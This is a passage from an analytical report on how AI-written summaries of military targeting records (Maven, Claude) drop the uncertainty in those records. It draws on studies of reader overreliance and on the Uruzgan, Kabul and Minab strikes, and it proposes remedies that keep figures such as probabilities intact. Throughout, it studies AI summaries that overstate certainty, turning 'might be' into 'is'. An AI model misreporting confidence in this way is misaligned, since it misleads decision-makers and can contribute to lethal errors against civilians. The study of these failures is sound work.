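The trained system still used GPT-5.2, but only to list the pieces of furniture the speaker might mean and to rate each one. The list left out about a fifth of the possibilities that fitted the sentence, and the network couldn't add them back. Similarly, a list with only the courier and the shopkeeper doesn't include the possibility of a stranger.

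## Whether readers notice missing doubt

The fourth premise is that readers assume a more confident statement rests on stronger evidence. Suppose the recorded probability that track 1 is the courier is 0.62, but an officer reads only "Track 1 is the courier." If the premise is true, the officer's own estimate will be well above 0.62.

An officer who sees only the rewrite would find it hard to notice the missing doubt. In Belem and colleagues' test, even people who saw both texts agreed only weakly about which sounded more certain.

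### Judging an answer by its wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge answers from language models. In the first of two experiments, 122 people read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation in the model's usual style, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers measured the model's internal confidence using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which the readers never saw.

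Readers overestimated the accuracy of the exam answers and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' ratings scored about 0.6. Little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful reached the readers.

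The same measure helps with the objection that experienced officers learn to discount confident prose. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 700 gave the identification a probability of 0.95 and 300 gave it 0.60. A reader who sees those figures would score 0.78, while one who sees the same unhedged sentence every time would score exactly 0.5, however sceptical they are. Discounting can bring their belief down to the right average, 0.845, but it can't show them which sentences came from the weaker reports.

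### From "might be" to "is"

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone more directly. They had 304 American adults rate claims from 0 to 100, read an AI response and then rate the claims again. The AI was always right about factual claims, and it took the reader's side half the time on matters of opinion.

The responses came in three tones. The hedged version used phrases such as "might" or "I'm not sure", the emphatic version used words such as "undoubtedly", and the plain version had neither. The table's last column comes from the study's counts.

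| Tone | Average shift towards the AI's position, in points | Trials in which the reader moved away from it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17.5% |

When a model turns "might be" into "is", its wording moves from the first row to the second. In this experiment, that change increased the average shift by about half and roughly doubled the odds that a reader would change sides. Emphatic wording was not clearly better than hedged wording at getting people to change sides. An officer who watches for boastful language could therefore miss the plain wording, which was more persuasive. The researchers also noticed that the language model's responses contained no hedges by default.

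People with weak initial beliefs changed them the most. An officer who knows about track 1 only from the summary is probably in that position. But the experiment measured persuasion and not error, because the AI's factual answers were always right and people who moved towards them became more accurate.

Some experiments have found much larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". In a later test of this kind, from *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people saw a geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. They had little to go on besides that phrase, which may explain why wording matters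 so much in tests like this.

Wu and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and others that found first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers. Those hedges express uncertainty about the model's own knowledge, whereas a summary of a fused record has to report uncertainty already in the record. "I'm not sure" could make an officer distrust the software when the record's 0.62 is sound. These experiments don't show whether "the record gives 62%" would work as well.

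### Longer explanations

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Each step up in stated confidence raised readers' estimates, so people do respond to hedges when they see them.

Long explanations also made readers more confident in an answer than short ones did, and readers were least confident in answers with no explanation. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. But the extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference.

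*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect.

This is a particular danger for a record like track 1's. A summary that describes the courier's house, phone and habits will probably persuade more readers than the name alone. But those details may all come from the courier's file, in which case they are not evidence that the courier is the person on the track.

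Mator, Johnson and colleagues (2026), of the defence contractor Leidos, suspect in *CogSLLaM* that layout can have a similar effect, because bullet points and bold type can make a claim look more authoritative. They argue that many of the worst failures in summaries of cyber threats come from poor calibration rather than invented facts. In their example, the sources show unauthorised access at two regional utilities, but the summary describes a "widespread intrusion campaign". They propose software to catch such changes but haven't tested how readers respond to the changes.

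### Summaries compared with their sources

Most of these experiments compare one AI answer with another. Testing the premise requires comparing people who read a summary with people who read the source. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes such a comparison. Seventy people read either original product reviews or chatbots' summaries of reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

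That is a large difference for a small study, but the summaries may have sounded more positive without sounding more certain. There is also no correct rate of buying headphones to compare the answers with, as there is a correct probability for the courier. The study shows that a summary can lead people to a different decision than its source would, but it doesn't show whether missing doubt was the reason.

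Belem and colleagues also cite *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) as evidence that confident output changes beliefs more. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it can't add to Wu and colleagues' measurements, but it suggests how a belief might outlast the summary it came from. A person adopts a belief because of what an AI wrote, acts on it, and later reasons from it as if it were their own. For example, an officer who reads "Track 1 is the courier" might order a drone to follow the track, and the footage would then be labelled as showing the courier. By the next day, the officer may not remember that the identification came from a summary.

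### Aircraft, cadets and automation bias

People sometimes rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies, which researchers call automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Usually, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

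People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer on the AI's advice. The predicted rate rose from 20% for those with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Many of Maven's users may be near that peak. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

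Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that future officers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer from the AI. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages are of all the easier trials, including ones where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the others.

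The cadets also considered how well tested the aid was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested aid and 4.6% of the time after advice from one still in testing. The comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%.

This is the best available evidence that military readers differ from the public. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. The researchers also counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the trials, but that figure seems to include people who kept an answer that already matched the advice.

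The result is less reassuring about summaries than about aircraft. The cadets had looked at the aircraft themselves and had their own opinion to defend, while an officer reading about track 1 may not have one. The cadets could also take reliability into account because the researchers described it to them. If a summary leaves out the 0.62, even a careful reader has no such description.

### Analysts and Maven users

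People who work with probability words professionally can still read them differently. Kent's colleagues disagreed widely about what a phrase they had approved themselves meant. Training might even make a missing hedge more misleading, because someone used to reports that mark judgements as "likely" or "unlikely" could reasonably take an unmarked sentence for an established fact.

No published study seems to have measured how confident analysts or officers become after reading a language model's summary of a record with known probabilities. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reported that it was still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information such models generate and how much it affects their trust.

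The closest study with working analysts comes from computer security. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, 18 Google security analysts chose between two summaries of the same incident and explained their choice. Some summaries were written by people, some by a model, and some by both together. These preferences don't measure calibration, since an analyst might prefer a summary because it reads as more decisive.

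People within the intelligence agencies worry that analysts are as easily swayed as anyone else. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. She reports no measurements to support this argument.

The story of the sceptical army targeter whom Maven won over is also anecdotal. Katrina Manson, who tells it, believes the speed of the process is eroding people's ability to cross-check, according to GZERO Media. Witnesses at a September 2026 hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

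The targeter's growing trust would have been sensible if 95 of the first 100 targets he checked had been correct, but it would also have made him less likely to catch the next mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Good performance on routine targets could therefore leave operators less prepared for a doubtful one.

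### Would a careful reader open the source?

An officer could open the fused record and find the 0.62, and some surely do. But the flat sentence gives them no particular reason to check, and at the speeds claimed for Maven they would have minutes for each target.

Readers' trust also depends on what they use to check an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people decided whether to accept AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Some could check the answers against the original document, some against passages retrieved from it, and some against supporting text written by a language model. The last group trusted the AI more, by 0.97 of a standard deviation compared with the document group and 0.82 compared with the passage group. They also accepted more of its answers. An officer who checks a summary by asking the chatbot a follow-up question may therefore gain confidence without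 seeing any of the evidence.

Contradictions can prompt people to look more closely. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, notes that people overrelied less on the advice when wrong explanations contained inconsistencies or when sources were cited. In the Takhar case, a summary that called the name Amanullah an alias would have removed such a contradiction before the reader could question it.

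### If readers ignore hedges

The argument would be weakest if officers ignore doubt even when the summary includes it. They would then be overconfident whatever the wording, so dropping or restoring a "possibly" would make little difference.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI whose certainty was sometimes high and sometimes low. They were reliably less confident in their decisions when the AI was less certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence.

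The effect that Wu and colleagues measured is also small compared with the error. Their plain and hedged responses differed by 5 points. Suppose an unhedged sentence leaves an officer 95% sure that track 1 is the courier, when the record gives 62%. A hedge that lowered the officer's confidence by 5 points would still leave it 28 points above the record.

Even a well-chosen hedge may not improve decisions. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings from their second experiment in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's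 answer would have been right in 39% of those cases.

The readers in the exam experiments had little use for the doubt, because they mostly didn't know the subject and had to pick an answer anyway. Unlike them, an officer who learns that the identification is only 62% likely can wait or send the drone lower for another look, rather than name someone else.

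## How doubt was lost before three strikes

The fifth premise is that no later step restores the doubt once an officer has read "Track 1 is the courier" and believed it. The doubt could return if a lawyer, a drone crew or a commander asked how certain the identification is and someone then looked up the 0.62.

Investigators and reporters have reconstructed three US strikes in enough detail to examine how doubt was lost before each one: Uruzgan in 2010, Kabul in 2021, and Minab, in southern Iran, in 2026. Each time, the weapons hit the intended vehicles or building, but the attackers were wrong about who was inside.

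Three failures can't show how often reviewers fail, because when a reviewer notices a weak identification and stops a strike, the file usually stays secret. No public evidence shows that a language model's summary caused any of the three strikes, and those in Uruzgan and Kabul happened before Maven had a language model. But the cases do show that doubt can get lost when people pass information on, and a fair judgement of language models has to compare them with people doing the same work.

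### Uruzgan: from "child" to "adolescent"

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team was working with Afghan troops in a village in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. Some miles away, two SUVs and a pickup were carrying families, students and shopkeepers. When an aircraft's crew saw the vehicles moving, the team suspected that they carried the fighters.

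A Predator drone followed the convoy for more than three hours. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched its video and typed their observations into a text chat. The drone's crew in Nevada read the chat, watched the same video and spoke by radio to the captain's radio operator, who passed the information to the captain. The captain's team couldn't see the convoy themselves.

David Cloud of the *Los Angeles Times* published long extracts from the crew's transcript in *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy* (2011). Early on, the pilot asked whether an object beside one man was a rifle. The camera operator replied that it might just be a warm spot where the man had been sitting. The pilot said he had hoped to make out a rifle. Other reports of possible weapons followed, and by 7:40 that morning the captain's grounds for attacking included "the weapons we've identified".

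Reports of children changed in the opposite direction. When the screeners reported at least one child, the camera operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners should have said "possible child" and asked why they were so quick to identify children but not rifles. He later told the ground team that the screeners saw 21 men of military age and two possible children.

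The radio operator then asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator answered that they were more like adolescents or teens, and the pilot agreed. Soon after, the pilot reported that the screeners now counted only one adolescent. The radio operator promised to tell the captain and added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

This changed what the report implied about the convoy. Suppose the captain thought the convoy was 80% likely to be hostile, and that small children are ten times as likely to travel with civilians as with an attacking force. A report of small children should then lower the probability to 29%. If teenagers are equally likely in both kinds of convoy, a report of teenagers should leave it at 80%. So the word "adolescent" could make the sighting useless as evidence about whether the convoy was hostile, even if nobody denied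 that the screeners had seen somebody young.

The screeners revised their own count, so the drone crew wasn't responsible for every change. The captain also had reason to fear an attack and had to rely on people who could see the road. But the crew relayed information unevenly, demanding that children be described as "possible" while being eager to find weapons.

Helicopters destroyed the vehicles soon after 8:40. Cloud reports that, by the US count, the attack killed 15 or 16 men and wounded 12 people, including a woman and three children. Elders from the victims' villages told him it killed 23 people, including boys aged three and four.

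Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army's investigation, found that the captain lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles. He criticised the drone crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. He also blamed command posts for failing to give the captain the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat. The crew therefore understated the doubt in its reports to the captain, and staff officers who could have corrected this failed to do so.

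The attack fits this reference's definition of a signature strike because the captain chose the targets for their number, apparent age, movements and supposed weapons, without knowing their names. However, many writers reserve the term for planned drone attacks away from a battlefield, whereas this captain believed he was protecting his own troops.

### Kabul: reading a working day as an attack plan

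On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in the city. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International. On 17 September, the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

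General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said that day that more than 60 pieces of intelligence had pointed to another imminent attack, and that a white Corolla kept coming up in them. A white Corolla had then stopped at a compound that analysts associated with the local branch of Islamic State, and the drone followed it for about eight hours.

The tracking seems to have worked well. The analysts followed one car across a crowded city and had its position when the missile struck. But they mistook it for the car in the warnings, and they interpreted everything the driver did on that basis. The driver, Ahmadi, stopped at several places, picked up passengers and loaded containers. Reporters from the *New York Times* later pieced together his day from security cameras and interviews, and found that the passengers were colleagues and the containers held water he was taking home.

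A hypothetical calculation shows how harmless acts can add up. Suppose Kabul has 5,000 white Corollas and one carries a bomb. The bomber will certainly stop at the compound, as will one in 200 of the other drivers. A Corolla that stops there has about a 4% chance of carrying the bomb. If its driver then does five ambiguous things, such as loading a container, each 1.2 times as likely for a bomber as for anyone else, the probability rises only to 9%. If analysts who already suspect the driver treat each act as three times as likely for a bomber, their estimate rises to 91%.

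The extra confidence comes from double-counting the suspicion, first as the starting probability and then as a reason to find each new act sinister. This happens even though all five observations are real and separate. A screener who saw only one clip and didn't know what anyone suspected might have described a man loading containers.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021. He called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of law, but he identified "confirmation bias" and "communication breakdowns" among the causes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to see new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He recommended assigning someone on the strike team to challenge the identification.

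Said's recommendation matters here because the main doubt in Kabul may never have been stated in a form that anyone could pass on. Screeners in Uruzgan typed that they saw a child, but in Kabul nobody seems to have argued the alternative, that this was a man doing his job, strongly enough for the decision-makers to weigh it.

The other doubt was about bystanders. Said found that the video showed a child in the strike area about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned that civilians, possibly including children, were in the area. The warning came seconds before the missile hit, too late to stop it.

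Officials continued to use confident language after the strike, and for more than two weeks the public heard mostly the more certain account. Central Command pointed to "significant secondary explosions" as a sign that the car had carried explosives, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". Investigators later thought a gas tank was the more likely source of the blast. The *New York Times* obtained Central Command's investigation through a lawsuit, and Azmat Khan reported in January 2023 that analysts had seen signs of possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike.

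This strike also fits the definition of a signature strike, since the military targeted a driver based on his car, stops and cargo without knowing who he was. The military's legal justification was self-defence against an imminent attack, which is compatible with that description.

### Minab: a school on the target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

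Sources give different death tolls. Bloomberg's investigation counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, according to Kalinin's Russian summary for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026). A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's reporter in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it at 175 or more.

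The UN mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself, not a neighbouring target, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for Antiwar.com, which campaigns against US military action. The mission found that the Americans had not checked the target thoroughly enough to learn that it was a school, but it did not conclude that they knew children were inside. Its report also cites civil society organisations, which thought the most likely explanation was a failure to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence.

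The mistake started with how the building was labeled. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (The New York Times, 2026) cites people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, who said the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as a military target. Bloomberg's sources said military intelligence had classified the site for years as belonging to the Guard Corps. But nearly ten years of satellite images showed new walls and entrances that separated the school from the compound.

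Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the building in Minab a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Minab was not a signature strike, since nobody chose the building because of how the people in it behaved. The case still belongs here because the coordinates were right and the identification was wrong, though the doubt was about a building's use rather than a person's name.

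### A correction in another system

In 2019, an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Kalinin's summary of Bloomberg gives the same account and adds that nobody entered the information in the main database.

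In Uruzgan, the screeners' doubt reached the next person in a weaker form. The analyst's note in Minab stayed accurate for seven years but apparently never reached the next person, so it had no effect. Albergotti's military experts said planners would have removed the site from the target list if they had identified it as a school, so one sentence in the right database could have been enough to get it removed.

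The entry in the target database had another weakness, which comes from how labels age. Like a moving truck's position, a label such as "naval facility" becomes less certain between checks, since buildings change hands and purposes. Suppose analysts were 99% sure of a site's use when they classified it, and that 2% of such sites change use every year. If nobody looks again for ten years, the probability that the label is still right is

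0.99 × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.81.

The figures are invented, and real military sites may change less often. But software that stores only the label will display the same words however old the label is. An ellipse on a map can be enlarged to show that a position is out of date. A word like "naval" can't be adjusted that way, so its age has to be shown by the date of the last check, and readers have to see that date and act on it.

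If a language model had summarised this entry faithfully, it would have called the school a naval site, because the correction was in a system the model couldn't read. Almost all of the summary's overconfidence would have come from the record.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

The military had a way to signal that a label was old. In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in important databases that the intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and had then approved strikes, including the one on the school. Cohen recounts that two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the mistake.

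The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, also citing CNN's reporting, adds that the warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, with instructions to verify the intelligence again. All of this comes from anonymous sources.

If the report is accurate, this part of the case doesn't fit the charge of laundering, because the signs of doubt were on the screen or in the commanders' messages. A summary that repeated "this information is out of date" might also have been ignored, since better wording can't protect people when someone decides to skip the check.

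The warnings were also much less specific than the analyst's note. They concerned old data and apparently didn't mention a school. Suppose 1,000 targets are awaiting approval, three of them are wrong, and the warning appears on 600, including those three. A target with a warning then has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.3% for the whole list. An officer who sees warnings on most of the list will soon find them easy to dismiss. Nobody has published how many of the real targets had a warning.

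That might explain why people dismissed the alerts, but it doesn't justify dismissing them. Such an alert is meant to make someone look again, which would have taken little effort here. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* story reprinted by the Oman Observer, reports that officers are expected to check older DIA data against newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Even an error rate of three targets in 1,000, which would be tiny for most databases, could include a school.

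A related legal question is whether the attackers took enough care. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the inquiry's early findings showed a violation of the laws of war, because the military must take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to attack a school. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and it called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". It described the attackers' mental state as recklessness, which usually means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway. If commanders received the warnings and passed over them, that would support the finding.

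### Did people or software fail?

In the first weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti reported on 18 March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead. In his account, people had compiled the target list over decades, missed the changes in the satellite images, and overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because software can process far more information than human analysts can. He added that even an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

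This is a good argument for using AI to check old targets. It is a weaker defense of the AI the military already had, because Maven was in use and nobody has shown that it flagged the school. Albergotti explains how the school could have gone unflagged. Human reviewers normally look over a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. That software might have found the walls, but reviewers who didn't compare the images themselves had little reason to ask for it.

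Bloomberg's account, published in September, adds a reason why people may not have looked. According to Kalinin, participants in the inquiry said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. These staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, but a program that doesn't check the age of its data gives no warning whether the data is good or bad. Their reliance on Maven differs from the automation bias in the aircraft experiments, in which people adopted a machine's wrong answer.

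Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. Both points may well be right, but they don't establish whether anyone had told Maven's users what it didn't check. If the staff and Palantir each believed that the other was checking, each had a reason to check less. The public doesn't know what users came to expect from the training or the screens.

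The two accounts therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources blame the people who maintained the list, and Bloomberg's sources describe other people who trusted software to catch mistakes in it. Relying on Maven for a check that it apparently didn't make was a human error, but people couldn't have made that error without Maven. CNN's later reporting also weakens Albergotti's point that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The re-verification warnings, if they appeared as CNN's sources say, gave reviewers a reason.

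Staff cuts removed another possible check. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had reduced its teams for limiting civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it examined the Minab site before the strike.

A long list of reviewers can give false reassurance. Suppose four people review a target, and each would miss a wrong label one time in five. If they check independently, all four will miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If they all read the same database entry, their errors are no longer independent, and in the worst case all four will miss it 20% of the time, as often as a single reviewer would. If each also assumes that the others have checked carefully and so catches only one error in five, all four will miss it 41% of the time, even when they look at different evidence. Analysts, lawyers, planners and final reviewers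 may all have handled the school's entry, but a signature from someone who only read the label adds hardly any evidence that the label is right.

### What Claude did in Minab

Claude was the language model in Maven at the time of the strike. Reports disagree about its part in targeting. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti writes that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, which is the description closest to this report's subject.

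None of these reports establishes that Claude summarised anything about the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played. A supplier can see little of classified work, so Claude could have done a great deal or nothing without his knowing.

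According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. Even if that is right, Maven includes much software that isn't a language model, and the recommendation could simply have passed on the database's label.

Amodei argued that the use of Claude hadn't broken his company's rules because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call in Minab. Both are probably right about who decided. But the fifth premise is about what that person can see. Someone who approves "naval facility" from a list, without the analyst's note or the date of the last check, can't tell from the list that the label was in doubt.

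### The inquiry after the strike

Doubt can also be useful after an attack, when it gives commanders reason to be wary of the next target on the same list. The US military has a standard procedure for reviewing attacks, called battle damage assessment. In the early stages, analysts establish whether the weapons hit and damaged the intended target. In a third stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence, including images, to work out what happened and how the strike affected the mission.

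According to CNN's sources, the military finished the early stages within a week and had evidence by then that the United States had hit the school, at least partly because of outdated intelligence. But nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A general from outside Central Command investigated separately and submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it and allowed only a handful of officers to see details from the interviews, although those details could have helped commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran.

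Officials offered CNN a different explanation. One said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run together. The official attributed the delay since April to a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That description fits what reporters have found about the database, the 2019 note and the warnings. Such long-running failures are also a reason to alert other users of the database quickly, since an unlinked tool could hold corrections for other sites.

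One source believed that the Pentagon was in "damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the general who ran the DIA later lost his job. If analysts learned that an unwelcome assessment could end a career, they would have been less likely to write another. The sources don't prove that this was the motive in the Minab case.

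By 23 October 2026, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry, and EconoTimes described the role of AI as unresolved. Trump had told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

### How people pass on doubt

People may distort doubt differently from language models. In Uruzgan, the drone crew's changes mostly favoured the conclusion that the convoy was hostile, and in Kabul the analysts' suspicion influenced what they saw. Belem and colleagues found almost no sign of this kind of bias when language models reworded scientific claims. If that also held for intelligence, a model might relay it more fairly than an excited crew. The model could still make every claim sound more certain, and a user could reintroduce the crew's bias by asking, "What weapons do they have?" Nobody has tested either possibility on targeting records.

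People can also ask for missing details, as the radio operator did when he asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. His question should have restored the doubt, but it failed because it went back to the crew members who had already argued against the report rather than to the screeners who had made it. An officer who questions a chatbot about its own summary faces a similar risk.

The analysts in the Takhar strike had a similar clue, the name Amanullah, but dismissed it as an alias. As in Uruzgan, the people involved had the contrary evidence and explained it away. In Minab, by contrast, the most important evidence never reached them. A summariser that preserved every hedge in its input might have helped in Uruzgan, where a plain "at least one child" could have reached the captain. It could have done little in Kabul, where the analysts did not include the contrary explanation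 in their reading of the video, and nothing in Minab unless someone had connected the summariser to the 2019 note.

Speed makes all of these failures more dangerous. Stan reports that the US military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If each approved target had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong strike that day would have been 63%. A reviewer could therefore be justified in being 99.9% sure of each target even though the list probably contained a mistake.

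## Ways to keep doubt attached to a finding

Better wording might have helped in Uruzgan but not in Minab. Remedies therefore have to address different premises of the argument, and most address only one.

### One record, two summaries

This invented record describes a building at the northern edge of a village.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Position | accurate to 12 metres |
| Identity | weapons store 0.61, grain store 0.29, something else 0.10 |
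| Reports of weapons | two, from November 2019, both from one informant |
| Latest imagery | November 2019, seven years old, showing lorries in a walled yard |

A language model could summarise it like this:

> The weapons store is at the northern edge of the village, at a position accurate to 12 metres. Two reports describe weapons there, and imagery shows lorries in a walled yard.

A summary that keeps the doubt is 25 words longer:

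> A building at the northern edge of the village has a 61% chance of being a weapons store and a 29% chance of being a grain store. Its position is accurate to 12 metres. Both reports of weapons come from one informant. The latest imagery, which shows lorries in a walled yard, is seven years old.

| Subject | Summary that hides the doubt | Summary that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | "accurate to 12 metres" | the same |
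| Identity | "The weapons store" | 61%, with a rival at 29% |
| Sources | "Two reports" | one informant behind both |
| Age | "imagery shows" | seven years old |

The short version presupposes in its first three words that the building is a weapons store. The claim is easy to miss because it is never made directly. The lorries add detail but little evidence, since a grain store needs them too.

### Fields the model can quote but not rewrite

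Software can prevent a model from altering a figure by inserting the figure in the model's place. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had models write sentences with references to fields in a table, such as a basketball team's city or score. A separate program replaced each reference with the value from the table. For the building, the model would write a reference to "identity probability", and the program would insert 61%. This addresses the third premise, that models strengthen or drop expressions of doubt.

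In a check of basketball summaries, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. Ordinary software that tried to match finished text to the table afterwards was right less than half the time. In some of the other tests, up to 4% of the texts had a reference that the program couldn't fill, so the reader saw "undefined". A visible gap is a nuisance, but it is safer than a wrong number. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

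The model still writes the words around the figure, and it can leave the reference out. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes checking numbers just before they appear on the screen and marking a number "verified" only if it matches an entry in the source data. Solatorio proves that an invented number can't get the mark. But in the short summary of the building, "12 metres" would get the mark, and nothing would show that the 61% was missing. Solatorio warns that users may take such marks as a guarantee of the whole answer.

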